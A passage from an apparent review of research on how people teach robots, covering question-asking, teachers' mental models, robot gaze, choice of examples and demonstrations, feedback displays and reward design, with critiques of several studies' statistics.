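When the robot includes its guess in a question, people who don't know the answer may simply agree. Other kinds of information carry less of this risk. Suppose the guess is right 70% of the time, half of the people the robot asks know the answer, and the other half always say yes. The robot will hear "yes" 85% of the time, and its guess will be right in about 82% of those cases. If it assumes that people's answers are correct 95% of the time, it will calculate a 98% chance that its guess is right after hearing "yes". A "no" is much more informative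 in this example, because only people who know the answer say it.

Wording can have a similar effect. The learners in Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment added "right?" to a question when they strongly expected a yes. The researchers suggest that a robot could use such wording to show its teacher what it expects. This could help an attentive teacher spot a misunderstanding, but it could also make the misunderstanding easier for an inattentive teacher to approve.

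How readily people go along with a robot is uncertain. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* reports an experiment in which 100 people watched a slide show of a theft and then answered questions from a person or a small robot. When a human interviewer mentioned objects that had not been in the scene, people's recall became 40% less accurate. The article presents robot interviewers as a way to avoid this problem, which suggests that robots may mislead people less easily. But this may not apply to a household robot that offers a guess, because it is asking for help, whereas the interviewers mentioned false details as if they were facts. A teacher who isn't sure may agree with the robot's guess out of politeness or to end the conversation.

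### The order of questions and the teacher's effort

Even a series of clear, neutral questions can tire the teacher. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that choosing each question only for its value to the robot can make the teacher slower or less accurate. This would undermine the usual claim that fewer questions mean less work. For example, a robot might have three questions about a cup and three about a knife. The teacher changes subject once if the robot asks all the cup questions first, but five times if it alternates, even though the answers contain the same information.

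Racca and colleagues designed a strategy to keep the teacher's workload low by taking the flow of the questions into account. They compared it with uncertainty sampling, in which the robot asks about whatever it is least sure of, and with a hybrid of the two. After running simulations, they had 26 people answer questions from a Nao robot that used these strategies. The researchers found the hybrid a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. Designers still have to choose that balance, and someone answering a robot's questions after a day's work may want a different one from a laboratory volunteer.

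A question that is informative for the robot can also confuse the person answering it. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) discusses a robot that has learned where to stack each dish but not how high to carry it. The robot could show the teacher two movements that both stack the dishes correctly, one high and one low, and ask which is better. The teacher would then see what the robot has learned and what it is still unsure about. But the robot would learn little from the answer, and more informative questions often look arbitrary or misleading to people.

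### Questions that people ignore

Active learning algorithms usually rely on getting an answer to every question. Cakmak and colleagues told participants they didn't have to do what Simon asked, then recorded how often participants used their next turn to label the pair Simon had asked about. Participants answered a larger share of the constant questions than of the selective or invited ones, although the researchers had expected more cooperation when Simon asked less often.

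One reason may be that teachers who had controlled the session from the start didn't want to give up their own plan when Simon asked something. Another is that more of the selective and invited questions were pointless. Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to be replaced at a time. If the pair it needed labelled differed from the current pair in both shapes, it had to ask for an intermediate pair first, even if it could already classify that one. Most of the questions people declined in the selective mode were for intermediate pairs like this. Some teachers tested Simon on the pair instead of labelling it, and found that Simon already classified it correctly. One of them said he could no longer be sure that Simon "was asking for the right examples".

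Cakmak and colleagues suspect that Simon's pointless questions also made people less willing to answer its useful ones, although they did not test this separately. They had limited Simon to replacing one shape at a time to make its requests easier to follow, but this limit also produced the pointless questions that led some teachers to doubt the rest.

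## What teachers believe about the robot, and how they adapt to it

While Simon's teachers taught it about paper shapes, they also learned how far they could trust its questions. Something similar happens in every teaching loop. Teachers can't see the robot's estimates, so they form a mental model of it (their beliefs about what it perceives, how it learns and how it decides) and adjust their teaching to fit.

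In Sophie's Kitchen, many teachers used object rewards to point out what Sophie should use next, but some stopped believing that this worked. Thomaz and colleagues compared the first quarter of each session with the last and found that many people had tried object rewards early on and then given them up. These people had correctly noticed that a reward had the same effect whether or not they clicked on an object. But they may still have tried to guide Sophie with ordinary rewards.

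Many teachers also described Sophie as a "stage" learner, one that improves in sudden jumps. A Q-learner does look like this from outside, because it explores fairly randomly while it updates its estimates, and people see the results only when it starts again after a failure. Some teachers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie hadn't reacted to it at once.

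Thomaz and colleagues conclude that many people quickly found the right mental model without knowing the algorithm. Seventeen of the 18 participants taught Sophie to bake the cake. But some had experience with machine learning, which may have helped them make sense of her behaviour. The discovery also came too late to be most useful, because Q-learning benefits more from rewards at the start of training than near the end.

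### Gaze that shows uncertainty

In a follow-up, Thomaz and Breazeal let teachers see what Sophie was considering before she acted. *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) describes how, before each action, Sophie looked at the objects involved in the actions she might take next. If her estimates clearly favoured the bowl, she looked at the bowl and went ahead. If the flour, eggs and spoon seemed about equally good, she looked at each, which took longer. Teachers could give guidance only while she was looking, so they had the most time to guide her when she was least certain.

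According to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Sophie's gaze helped people give more informative rewards, which sped up her learning. Their summary gives no figures. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the gaze itself, because a longer pause also gives a teacher more time to think. Comparing the gazing version with one that paused for just as long without moving its eyes would separate the two effects.

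### What people infer from watching a robot learn

A teacher's actions are only indirect evidence of the teacher's beliefs. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) therefore had people watch robots learn without teaching them, and asked these observers what they thought was happening.

Nine people first watched a Q-learner find its way across a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They talked about its goals and knowledge, and how it made decisions and learned. One thought it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function didn't mention safety. Another thought it was following a plan of one step down and one right, then two down and one right. The set-up encouraged people to describe the learner as a person, because it appeared on screen as a human-like figure and the researchers had asked what was going on in its "brain".

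A larger study replaced the figure with the cleaning robot and the medication-pushing arm from *Teaching is a Process*. The 34 participants were good at judging how much the robots had learned. They correctly rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as the faster one later.

Participants were less accurate about how the robots learned. Many reasonably mentioned trial and error or learning from rewards, but others thought the robots reasoned. One person said the cleaning robot had split the room into four quadrants and worked through them from right to left. That robot was a Q-learner, which kept a table of estimates and did not represent quadrants. Everyone had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning, yet only eight answers explicitly described a mechanism from machine learning.

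Hilpert and colleagues found the same four themes in both studies, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the second questionnaire asked about each theme by name. The contrast between judging a robot's progress and explaining it is more useful, because someone who can judge progress knows when to stop teaching but may not know what to change when the robot gets stuck.

### Triggers, objectives, signals and strategies

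In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert and colleagues analyse the 204 suggestions that the same 34 people made for helping the robots, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They divide a teaching decision into four parts, which they call TOSS:

| Part | Kinds they found | Example from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the behaviour that prompts the teacher | A pattern or a single event; judged against the robot's progress or against the task; wanted or unwanted | "it is overshooting a lot currently" |
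| Objective: what the teacher wants to change | How the robot moves, what it achieves, or what it knows | "give it the ability to map the room" |
| Signal: how the teacher communicates | Feedback, corrective advice, demonstration, information, or deliberate silence | "offering clearer rewards and penalties" |
| Strategy: the overall approach | Guiding the robot, changing the robot, changing the task, leaving it to explore, or supervising once it has mastered the task | "i wouldnt have that many vases" |

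Suppose the arm pushes the medication off the table. A teacher who thinks this was a single accident may wait, while one who sees a pattern may tell the arm to push more gently. A third might put a rail around the table. The parts can come in any order, and people often skip some. For example, someone who removes the vases before the robot breaks any has changed the task without a trigger or a signal.

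People's objectives also reflect what they believe about the robot. Those who want to tell it where the vases are assume that it has some internal picture of the room that it can update. The cleaning robot had only its table of estimates, so it couldn't have used this information. Strategies can fail for a similar reason. Hilpert and colleagues call someone who wants to add a sensor an "engineer" and someone who gives step-by-step guidance a "coach", and warn that most interfaces serve only coaches. An engineer who has only a reward key may use it to send messages the algorithm can't interpret, as Sophie's teachers did.

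Hilpert and colleagues only asked participants what they would do, so that participants wouldn't have to adapt to a robot's flaws. But participants also never saw the evidence that makes people change their minds. If someone had asked Sophie's teachers at the start how they wanted to teach, many would presumably have chosen the object rewards they later abandoned.

The order of the questions may also have influenced participants' answers. They described the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning just before they said how they would help it. Someone who has just described what a robot knows is probably more likely to suggest telling it something.

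### Telling teachers whether they taught what they meant

Sophie's teachers had to work out for themselves whether a signal had done what they wanted. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried telling teachers this directly. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a Sudoku-like puzzle with tokens that differed in shape, colour and size. On each of up to 25 turns, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed, in ten words or fewer, what the tokens were meant to teach.

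The robot learned only from the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it the concept "unique colours". A language model matched the typed intention to the list of concepts, and a program computed

mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned on that turn)

The mismatch was 1 both when the robot learned nothing and when a teacher who wanted to teach "large" showed three small tokens.

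This formula ignores anything the teacher intended but failed to teach. If someone wants to teach unique shapes and unique colours, and the robot learns only the colours, the mismatch is 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. The paper gives 0.5 for this example, which comes from dividing by the number of intended concepts instead, so it is unclear which version the participants saw.

One group of 50 saw the average mismatch so far. A second saw only whether the robot had learned anything on the last turn, and the third saw neither. All three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth turn.

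| Feedback to the teacher | Average score (maximum 13) | "I have a correct mental model" (1–5) | "I was frustrated" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 10.52 | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 | 4.28 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 | 4.48 |

The mismatch group clearly did better than the group without feedback (p = 0.003), but its lead over the other feedback group is much less certain. Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which only just reached significance, and the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The two kinds of feedback also took different forms, a running average and a yes or no about the last turn.

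Richter and colleagues predicted that the mismatch score would help people understand how to teach the robot, and they consider this confirmed because the group given the score taught the robot more concepts over time. But the paper acknowledges that people in this group were no more likely to say they understood how the robot learned. They could have taught better without understanding more, because the score doesn't indicate success when someone accidentally teaches the robot the wrong thing. This can steer people away from a bad strategy without their knowing what is wrong with it.

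### A robot that predicts its teacher's next move

Typing an intention before every example is tedious. In Huang and colleagues' gaze study, the robot instead uses its gaze during the demonstration to show what it has learned. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot looks where it expects the object to go.

Suppose the robot is learning to sort objects into three bins. It assigns 70% probability to the rule "nearest bin" and 30% to "bin of the same shape". The teacher picks up a square nearest to bin 1, but the square bin is bin 3. The robot turns its head towards bin 1, at 70% of its top speed to show its confidence. The teacher then puts the square in bin 3, and the robot shifts probability to the shape rule. If it looks at the right bin for the next few objects, the teacher can stop teaching.

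Huang and colleagues tested the idea online with 87 people and a virtual learner that moved to the bin it predicted. The objects lay in two rings. Those in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the learner first without predictions and then with them. There were three kinds of learner:

| Learner | Effect of predictions on its final performance | Effect on the accuracy of teachers' beliefs about it |
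|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | No difference | Better for both rules |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | Better | No significant change |
| Unable to represent shape | Worse | Better for the shape rule |

The learner that couldn't represent shape kept predicting the wrong bin for objects in the outer ring. Teachers responded by giving it more examples from that ring and more examples overall, until they realised it would never learn the rule. The extra examples did more harm than good, probably because the learner had to distort what it had learned about distance to account for placements that only shape could explain.

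A wrong prediction looks the same whether the robot hasn't learned the rule yet or can't learn it at all, and the teachers used up examples finding out which it was. Their final beliefs were more accurate than without predictions, which is useful in a household, where someone might otherwise trust the robot to sort by shape. But they could have learned the same thing without using up any examples from a message at the start saying that the robot can't see shapes.

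In another test, 17 students taught a PR2, a large two-armed robot, that started with the strong preference for the nearest bin. The researchers didn't explain its gaze. Nine students realised that it showed what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The other eight thought the robot was watching the object, or acknowledging the demonstration because looking down at the bin in front of it resembled a nod. The robot learned better with gaze than without it only when its teacher had understood the gaze. The session with gaze always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but the students who misunderstood had the same practice. Hardly anyone noticed the changes in head speed.

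### Teaching a robot like a child or a dog

People who have never taught a robot may teach it as they would teach a child. In the 2014 study by Vollmer and colleagues, 59 adults with little or no experience of robots showed a full-size humanoid eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window and hanging up a phone. They believed it was trying to reproduce their movements, but it learned nothing. For each action, it followed one of two scripts no matter how often they repeated the demonstration, either copying the whole movement or moving the object straight to its final position.

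People demonstrated an action 1.56 times on average when the robot copied the movement, and 2.64 times when it took the straight route. The average was highest, at 2.99, when the robot took the straight route in an action like cleaning a window, where the movement itself is the goal. When people repeated a demonstration, they emphasised the important parts if the robot had got the action partly right, and simplified if it had got it wrong. These changes could have helped a child learn, but the robot kept doing the same thing.

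The robot's gaze affected teachers even before the robot had attempted an action. With some teachers, the robot watched the object or looked ahead to where the object would end up, as an attentive learner might. With others, it shifted its gaze randomly among relevant places, with timings taken from recordings of children aged one to two. With the rest, it stared at a fixed point.

| Robot's gaze | Average length of a demonstration | Average speed |
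|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 9.0 s | 0.24 m/s |
| Random | 8.9 s | 0.28 m/s |
| Fixed | 6.7 s | 0.32 m/s |

People were significantly slower with the attentive robot than with the staring one, much as adults slow down when they show something to an infant. But their speed didn't differ significantly between the attentive robot and the one with random gaze, even though random gaze gave them no information about what the robot had understood. Teachers seem to respond to signs that someone is watching, and may not check whether the gaze fits what they are doing.

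Whether this way of teaching helps depends on what the algorithm does with it. If someone lifts a cup slowly and far higher than necessary to show that it has to clear a bowl, a child will probably take the extra height as emphasis. A robot that copies positions will lift every cup that high, and one that copies timing will also move it as slowly as the teacher did. The algorithm benefits only if it treats the exaggeration as a sign of what matters and leaves it out of the movement. Encouragement causes a similar problem. "Good try" can keep a child going after a failure, but a Q-learner counts the praise as reward for the action that failed.

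It is less clear that people learn these habits from raising children or training animals. In Hilpert and colleagues' study of observers, 23 of the 34 participants had a pet and 20 had children, but neither made a major difference to the themes they mentioned. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference.

Dallas and colleagues discuss an exploratory study by Schrage-Prent, Preciado Vanegas and Baraka (2024), in which people programmed a robot using a method inspired by dog training. The robot responded to its teachers but did not learn, and its responsiveness gave them false beliefs about learning. A robot can obey every correction without remembering any of them, unlike a dog, which can be expected to remember some of a correction the next day.

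### When a robot only seems to understand

Dallas and colleagues suggest looking for such false beliefs by comparing when the robot actually updates with when the teacher first sees a sign of an update. If a robot shows signs of learning without updating, people put effort into corrections that change nothing. The two times can differ because the teacher expects the robot to change visibly during the lesson, as a human pupil would. The comparison is preliminary because the studies they reviewed came from one article's reference list and differed in much more than how often the robot updated.

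A robot's polite responses can mislead its teachers. In Hayes and colleagues' study, a dancing robot gave spoken feedback after each movement it was shown, and five of the 11 teachers said this made them believe it had understood well, until it made mistakes. Teachers may take a robot's "okay" to mean that it has followed the demonstration, as it usually would from a person, when the robot has only finished recording.

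Four of the 11 people partly blamed their own demonstrations for the robot's programmed mistakes, for example because they thought they had skipped a move or shown it unclearly. A teacher who believes this will try to improve a demonstration that may have been fine. Still, nine of the 11 said they had been good teachers.

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that after a robot failed, later successes restored its perceived reliability without an apology or explanation. In this online study, people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each one bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. But they were only watching, and a teacher who feels responsible for a failure may also need to know whether the demonstration caused it. The teacher can't tell that from a later success.

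A false impression of how a robot learns can still improve teaching. Dallas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. It seemed to be learning during the session, although it learned only once, afterward. People who taught this robot attached more importance to varied demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still, and their robot performed better. Its movements had correctly suggested that it needed variety. The attentive gaze of Vollmer and colleagues' robot, by contrast, made people take more care over demonstrations that no algorithm would use.

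Showing people what a robot has learned may also make them trust it more, according to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). The review lists this as a benefit, which it is if the robot has learned something. But people may trust a robot just as much when it only looks attentive, and its owner could then leave it alone with a task it has never learned.

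## Novices, experts and the effect of teaching instructions

Someone who misunderstands how a robot learns may still teach it well by choosing good examples. Expertise may help people choose them, but a teacher can be an expert in the task, in robotics or machine learning, or in teaching, so "novice" can mean several things. A gardener may know exactly which seedlings to throw away without ever having touched a robot. A robotics student can move a robot arm but may not recognise a sick plant. A dog trainer has practice in teaching, though perhaps not in a kind that suits a robot.

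In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) screened out anyone with a background in robotics or machine learning, but 36 of their participants worked at a horticultural site and were experts in the task, which was sorting plants. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) recorded experience with particular teaching methods. Five of their eight participants had never taught a robot by guiding its arm, and seven had never controlled one with gestures. Of the 16 participants in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), 14 had no experience of teaching by demonstration and nine had never interacted with a robot, but six were familiar with robot arms.

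### Two examples near the boundary

A good set of examples covers the situations the robot will meet and shows the boundary of the rule it has to learn. Suppose a robot should carry shopping bags weighing between 0 and 10 kg, using one arm for bags of up to 5 kg and two for heavier ones. A simple learner puts the boundary halfway between the heaviest one-arm bag and the lightest two-arm bag it has seen.

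One teacher shows ten clear cases, five bags of 1 kg or less and five of 7 kg or more. If the closest bags from the two groups weigh 1 and 7 kg, the examples fit any boundary between those weights. The learner picks the midpoint, 4 kg, and wrongly uses two arms for every bag between 4 and 5 kg. Another teacher shows only two bags, of 4.9 and 5.1 kg. That narrows the range to 0.2 kg, and the learner puts the boundary at 5 kg.

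According to the slides *A Computational Teaching Theory*, the error in a task like this shrinks roughly as 1/n with n random examples, and as 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses which n cases to ask about. Reaching 1% error would therefore take about 100 random examples or seven well-chosen questions. A teacher who knows the boundary needs two examples.

This works only if the learner already knows that weight is the feature that matters. If the 4.9 kg bag is blue and the 5.1 kg bag is red, a learner that also considers colour could conclude that red bags need two arms. The teacher also still has to give examples from the places where the robot will work, because two bags on the kitchen table don't teach it how to pick up a bag from the car.

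### Starting with the clearest case

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people on a university campus to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first placed photographs of objects along a ruler by how graspable the objects were, and labelled each "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up as few photographs as they thought necessary and told the robot the labels. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know this.

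Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, and six with the least graspable. Nobody started near their own boundary. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues classed 14 people as working inwards from both ends of the ruler, 14 as working from one end to the other, and three as showing only graspable objects. (A later summary by Cakmak and Thomaz says that most people worked inwards from both ends, but the published sequences show a tie.)

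All three people who gave only positive examples were in the group that could describe the objects freely. They may have thought they had explained the rule and didn't need counterexamples. The paper reports the difference between the groups as significant (p = 0.04), but an exact test, which is better for such small numbers, gives about 0.23.

Khan and colleagues offer a reason why starting with extreme cases might be sensible. People notice many features of an object, and may assume that the robot does too. Their model learner considers rules that put a threshold on a single feature, such as weight or size. It discards the rules that contradict the examples and picks one of the rest at random. In the shopping example, these are the shares of new bags it would get wrong after seeing two bags:

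| Features the learner considers | After bags of 4.9 and 5.1 kg | After bags of 0 and 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only | 0.5% | 25% |
| Weight and nine irrelevant features | 49.7% | 43.8% |

The second row assumes that the two bags differ on each irrelevant feature by a third of its range, which is the average for two random bags. The borderline pair leaves very few rules about weight and many wrong ones about colour or size, so the learner almost certainly picks a wrong one. The extreme pair leaves many more rules about weight, and some of those are nearly right.

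The gain is small, because after two bags this learner is close to guessing either way. As further examples rule out the irrelevant features, the best next pair moves towards the boundary, much as people's choices did when they worked inwards from both ends. The model doesn't explain why just as many people went from one end to the other. It also predicts that teachers should start at the boundary when objects differ in only one feature. Khan and colleagues had not yet tested this prediction.

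### Showing a task instead of just doing it

When the examples are demonstrations, the teacher also chooses how to move. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to move through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them without knowing the goal.

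For two of the goals, one route made it clearer where the person was heading. People who were only doing the task took that route in an average of 1.05 out of three trials, and people who were showing it took it in 1.82. Ho and colleagues model this by assuming that a teacher imagines what an observer would conclude from each route:

P(route | goal) = P(observer infers goal | route)^α / Σ P(observer infers goal | other route)^α

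The sum runs over all possible routes, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours clear ones. Suppose there are two routes, and an observer would be 90% sure of the goal after seeing one and 60% sure after seeing the other. The teacher takes the clearer route 60% of the time when α = 1 and 88% of the time when α = 5.

In a second experiment with another 60 people, each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a points penalty, while white tiles were always safe. People doing the task took efficient routes, but people demonstrating it crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. These detours helped a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm infer the rewards, even though the algorithm assumes that people are only doing the task.

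The participants thought they were teaching another person, so they might have moved differently for a robot. In a later paper on demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can carry special meaning because the demonstrator and the observer share an understanding of the situation. A robot that only copies the route will walk in the same loops.

### How many demonstrations are enough

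Teachers also have to decide when to stop. In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people guided a small robot arm through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone, which the researchers checked at 140 points. They measured

efficiency = share of the task the robot can do / number of demonstrations

Without feedback, people gave fewer demonstrations than they later did with it. Only seven did reasonably well, and most left the robot unable to succeed from much of the starting zone. When a display showed the path the robot would take from each point, green for success and red for failure, everyone taught it to succeed from nearly everywhere. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but the second figure is about 1.8 times the first, an increase of roughly 76%. Adding rules about where to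 give the next demonstration made no significant difference. Sena and Howard don't mention varying the order of the three conditions, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In the second experiment, the plant workers taught a larger arm to remove any of 100 plants from a tray. Each of the four groups had nine people, who taught for three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

| Feedback during teaching | Average efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants the robot couldn't handle |
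|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Robot tries four corner plants and one in the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Robot tries plants the teacher chooses | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

People in the group with the five test plants could see how well the robot generalised to plants nobody had demonstrated, and they gave hardly any redundant demonstrations. People who chose their own tests knew the task just as well but were much less efficient, so knowing how to sort plants apparently didn't mean they knew how to test a robot. Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration didn't help much either, although people in that group made no mistakes about which plant they were demonstrating, while each of the other groups made three or four.

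However, the group with the highest efficiency left the most plants uncovered. It missed 827 of the 2,700 plants in its 27 sessions, or about 31%, compared with 18% in the group without feedback. Teachers who stop early can score higher on efficiency, because one demonstration that covers 30% of the tray scores 30%, while five that cover all of it score 20%. Time was also short, because the robot's five attempts after every demonstration took about 25 seconds each, or about two minutes in total. The experiment therefore shows that this feedback made each demonstration more useful, but not that it produced a more capable robot within the time allowed.

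### Telling people which examples to give

Teachers can use feedback to find out what the learner needs, but a designer can also tell them at the start. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested the effect of such instructions in four web experiments with a virtual learner. They recruited people online without selecting for experience in teaching or machine learning.

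In the first experiment, 160 people taught the learner to recognise a type of cartoon face. The faces had 8 or 16 features, each with two possible values. An "angry" face, for example, had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, and the other features didn't matter. With 16 features, there are about 43 million rules of this kind, because each feature can be required to have one value, required to have the other, or irrelevant. Four examples are enough to single out the right one:

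1. Show an angry face. This leaves 65,536 rules, because each of its 16 features may or may not matter.
2. Show another angry face with all 14 irrelevant features reversed. Since the face is still angry, none of them can matter, which leaves four rules.
3. Reverse only the brows and label the face "not angry". The brows must matter, so two rules are left.
4. Restore the brows and reverse only the mouth. One rule is left.

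The researchers turned this method into instructions. The second step was to "change all properties that don't matter for angry face to the opposite value". The third was to change one property that did matter, and people then repeated this for each of the other properties that mattered. People without these instructions knew only that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would receive extra pay.

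| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Left the learner with exactly one rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Did so with as few examples as possible | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Learner's accuracy after the number of examples an optimal teacher needs | 39% | 82% |

(The learner answered "not sure" unless all its remaining rules agreed, and these answers counted as wrong.)

The instructions roughly doubled the learner's accuracy at that point and shortened the sessions, but almost half of the people who had them still failed to teach the exact rule. Fifty-seven of the 80 reported no problems following the instructions, but only 17 followed them perfectly, which means many made mistakes without noticing. Those who reported difficulties usually had trouble with the faces that weren't angry, because they had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed.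 Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples. They also suggest that the teacher could give only the first two examples, after which the learner would change one feature at a time and ask for the label.

This method also helps reconcile the two approaches to the shopping bags. The teacher uses the second face to rule out the irrelevant features before moving to the boundary. Without instructions, people often changed one feature at a time even when none of those features mattered. Cakmak and Thomaz think these people may have been teaching as they would teach a person, who might struggle to follow many changes at once.

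Many learning problems have no known optimal teaching method, so people in the other three experiments got looser advice. For the face task, they were told to vary the angry faces as much as possible and to choose non-angry faces that were "almost Angry face". This advice helped, but less than the exact steps did, because people didn't know how many examples to give or in what order.

In the third experiment, 40 people chose photographs to teach the learner to tell polar bears from other animals. Those given the advice did better after five examples (p = 0.046), but both groups ended with nearly perfect learners. Although people had been told that the learner compared only the colours in each part of the picture, they often chose a picture of a panda as a borderline case, which it was not for this learner. In the fourth experiment, another 40 people drew examples with a computer mouse to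 teach the Greek letter alpha, and the advice significantly improved the final accuracy.

Such instructions don't depend on the rule being taught, so designers have to write them only once for each kind of learner. But the experiments cover simple yes/no categories, and choosing a picture is much easier than guiding a robot arm to a difficult position.

### Getting the demonstration into the robot

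Even a well-chosen demonstration is of little use if the teacher can't carry it out. Vanc and colleagues compared guiding a robot arm by hand, using a joystick, and using hand gestures. Their eight participants taught three tasks on a board with a peg, a measuring probe and a cable. The robot then replayed each recording, usually at least three times. These are the shares of successful replays, with the average length of a demonstration in brackets:

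| Teaching method | Pick up a peg | Measure with a probe | Wrap a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding by hand | 88.0% (17.4 s) | 83.0% (19.5 s) | 58.1% (24.0 s) |
| Joystick | 99.2% (26.1 s) | 80.3% (39.2 s) | 53.1% (65.3 s) |
| Gestures | 92.7% (38.2 s) | 72.2% (41.6 s) | 48.8% (74.8 s) |

Guiding the arm by hand was fastest in every task. It was also the most reliable method for the probe and the cable, which required turning the gripper more or keeping contact longer, while the joystick was most reliable for the peg. With only eight participants, most of the differences in success are too small to rank the methods with confidence. The average questionnaire ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from only seven of the participants.

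The failures were mostly handling errors, such as a loose grip or a badly aligned probe, and seldom misunderstandings of the goal. Participants had already done the tasks with their own hand, so they knew what to do before they taught the robot. The study measured only whether the robot could repeat a recording in the same situation. A method that works well for recording one clean movement might still be tiring to use for the varied examples a robot needs to generalise.

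Ajanović and colleagues tried to make a long task easier by letting people teach it in steps. A robot arm had to move a carton from a box to a supermarket shelf. It could grasp the carton only from above in the box and only from the side at the shelf, so it had to put the carton down in between and grasp it again. Each participant taught the task both as one continuous movement and in steps of their own choosing. In both versions, they could correct the robot afterwards.

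Ten people did better with steps, five did better with the continuous movement, and one did equally well with both. A split like this could easily be due to chance, and the overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.98). But steps helped with one problem. Five people said they found it hard to know when to stop correcting the continuous movement, and kept correcting until the end of the task. With steps, they could keep the parts that worked and redo only the part that had failed.

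Ajanović and colleagues also cite a study of people working with robots in which experts cared more about efficiency and novices more about comfort. But neither they nor Vanc and colleagues report results separately for experienced and inexperienced participants, so these two recent studies can't show how much a person's experience improves the training data they collect.

### Experts who write faulty rewards

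Knowing how the algorithm works does not prevent mistakes either. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues found that people who knew reinforcement learning still wrote many faulty reward functions. The participants typically scored one action in one situation at a time by how good it seemed. Scores that each look sensible can together define the wrong task, as they did when people trained Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs. Booth and colleagues also found that adjusting a reward function by trial and error can make it suit the algorithm it was tested on but work badly with another.

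Experts are better able than those dog trainers to find a positive reward cycle because they can write down the return and check it, but they first have to think of checking the whole sequence.

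## Changing the algorithm or training the teacher

Instructions work on the teacher's side of a mismatch. When people don't teach as an algorithm expects, a designer can get them to teach differently, or can give the algorithm a better model of people. Most of the failed assumptions allow a repair on either side:

| Assumption that fails | Change the algorithm | Change what the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
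| Feedback is about the last action | Spread the credit over recent actions | Add a separate way to give guidance |
| Praise and punishment mirror each other | Count only immediate feedback | Add a separate way to encourage |
| The same action always earns the same feedback | Treat feedback as an advantage, as COACH does | Ask for judgements against the finished task (untested suggestion) |
| Errors are independent | Learn each teacher's habitual errors | Tell teachers how they tend to err |
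| Feedback never dries up | Go on using a learned model of the feedback | Show teachers the learner's score |
| Silence is neutral | Infer what silence means, as SABL's second version does | Tell teachers how the learner will read silence |
| People choose informative examples | Ask for the missing ones | Give one-off instructions |
| People compare behaviours by total reward | Assume a different standard of comparison | Train people to use the assumed one |

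Some changes to the algorithm work for every teacher and don't require anyone to teach differently. Such changes are harder to make when people err in different ways, because the algorithm then has to infer which kind of teacher it has.

### Learning how each teacher errs

In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) studied people who taught a simulated car to drive to an orange ball without hitting anything. The simplest way to teach the car is to drive it and let it copy, but a car that strays from the demonstrated path reaches situations nobody has shown it, and its mistakes accumulate. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the car drives instead, and the person turns a steering wheel to show how it should steer at each moment. The car stores these wheel angles as labels and retrains on them after the run.

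This covers the situations the car actually gets into, but it is awkward for the teacher, because the car doesn't respond to the wheel during the run. Some people turned the wheel too far and others not far enough. Some turned it too late and others too early. MIND MELD learns these habits and corrects for them:

1. The teacher corrects a series of prepared drives. A path planner that knows where the ball and the obstacles are computes the right wheel angle for every moment.
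2. A neural network learns to predict the difference between the right angle and the teacher's. Its inputs are the angles the teacher gave around that moment and a short list of numbers that describes the teacher.
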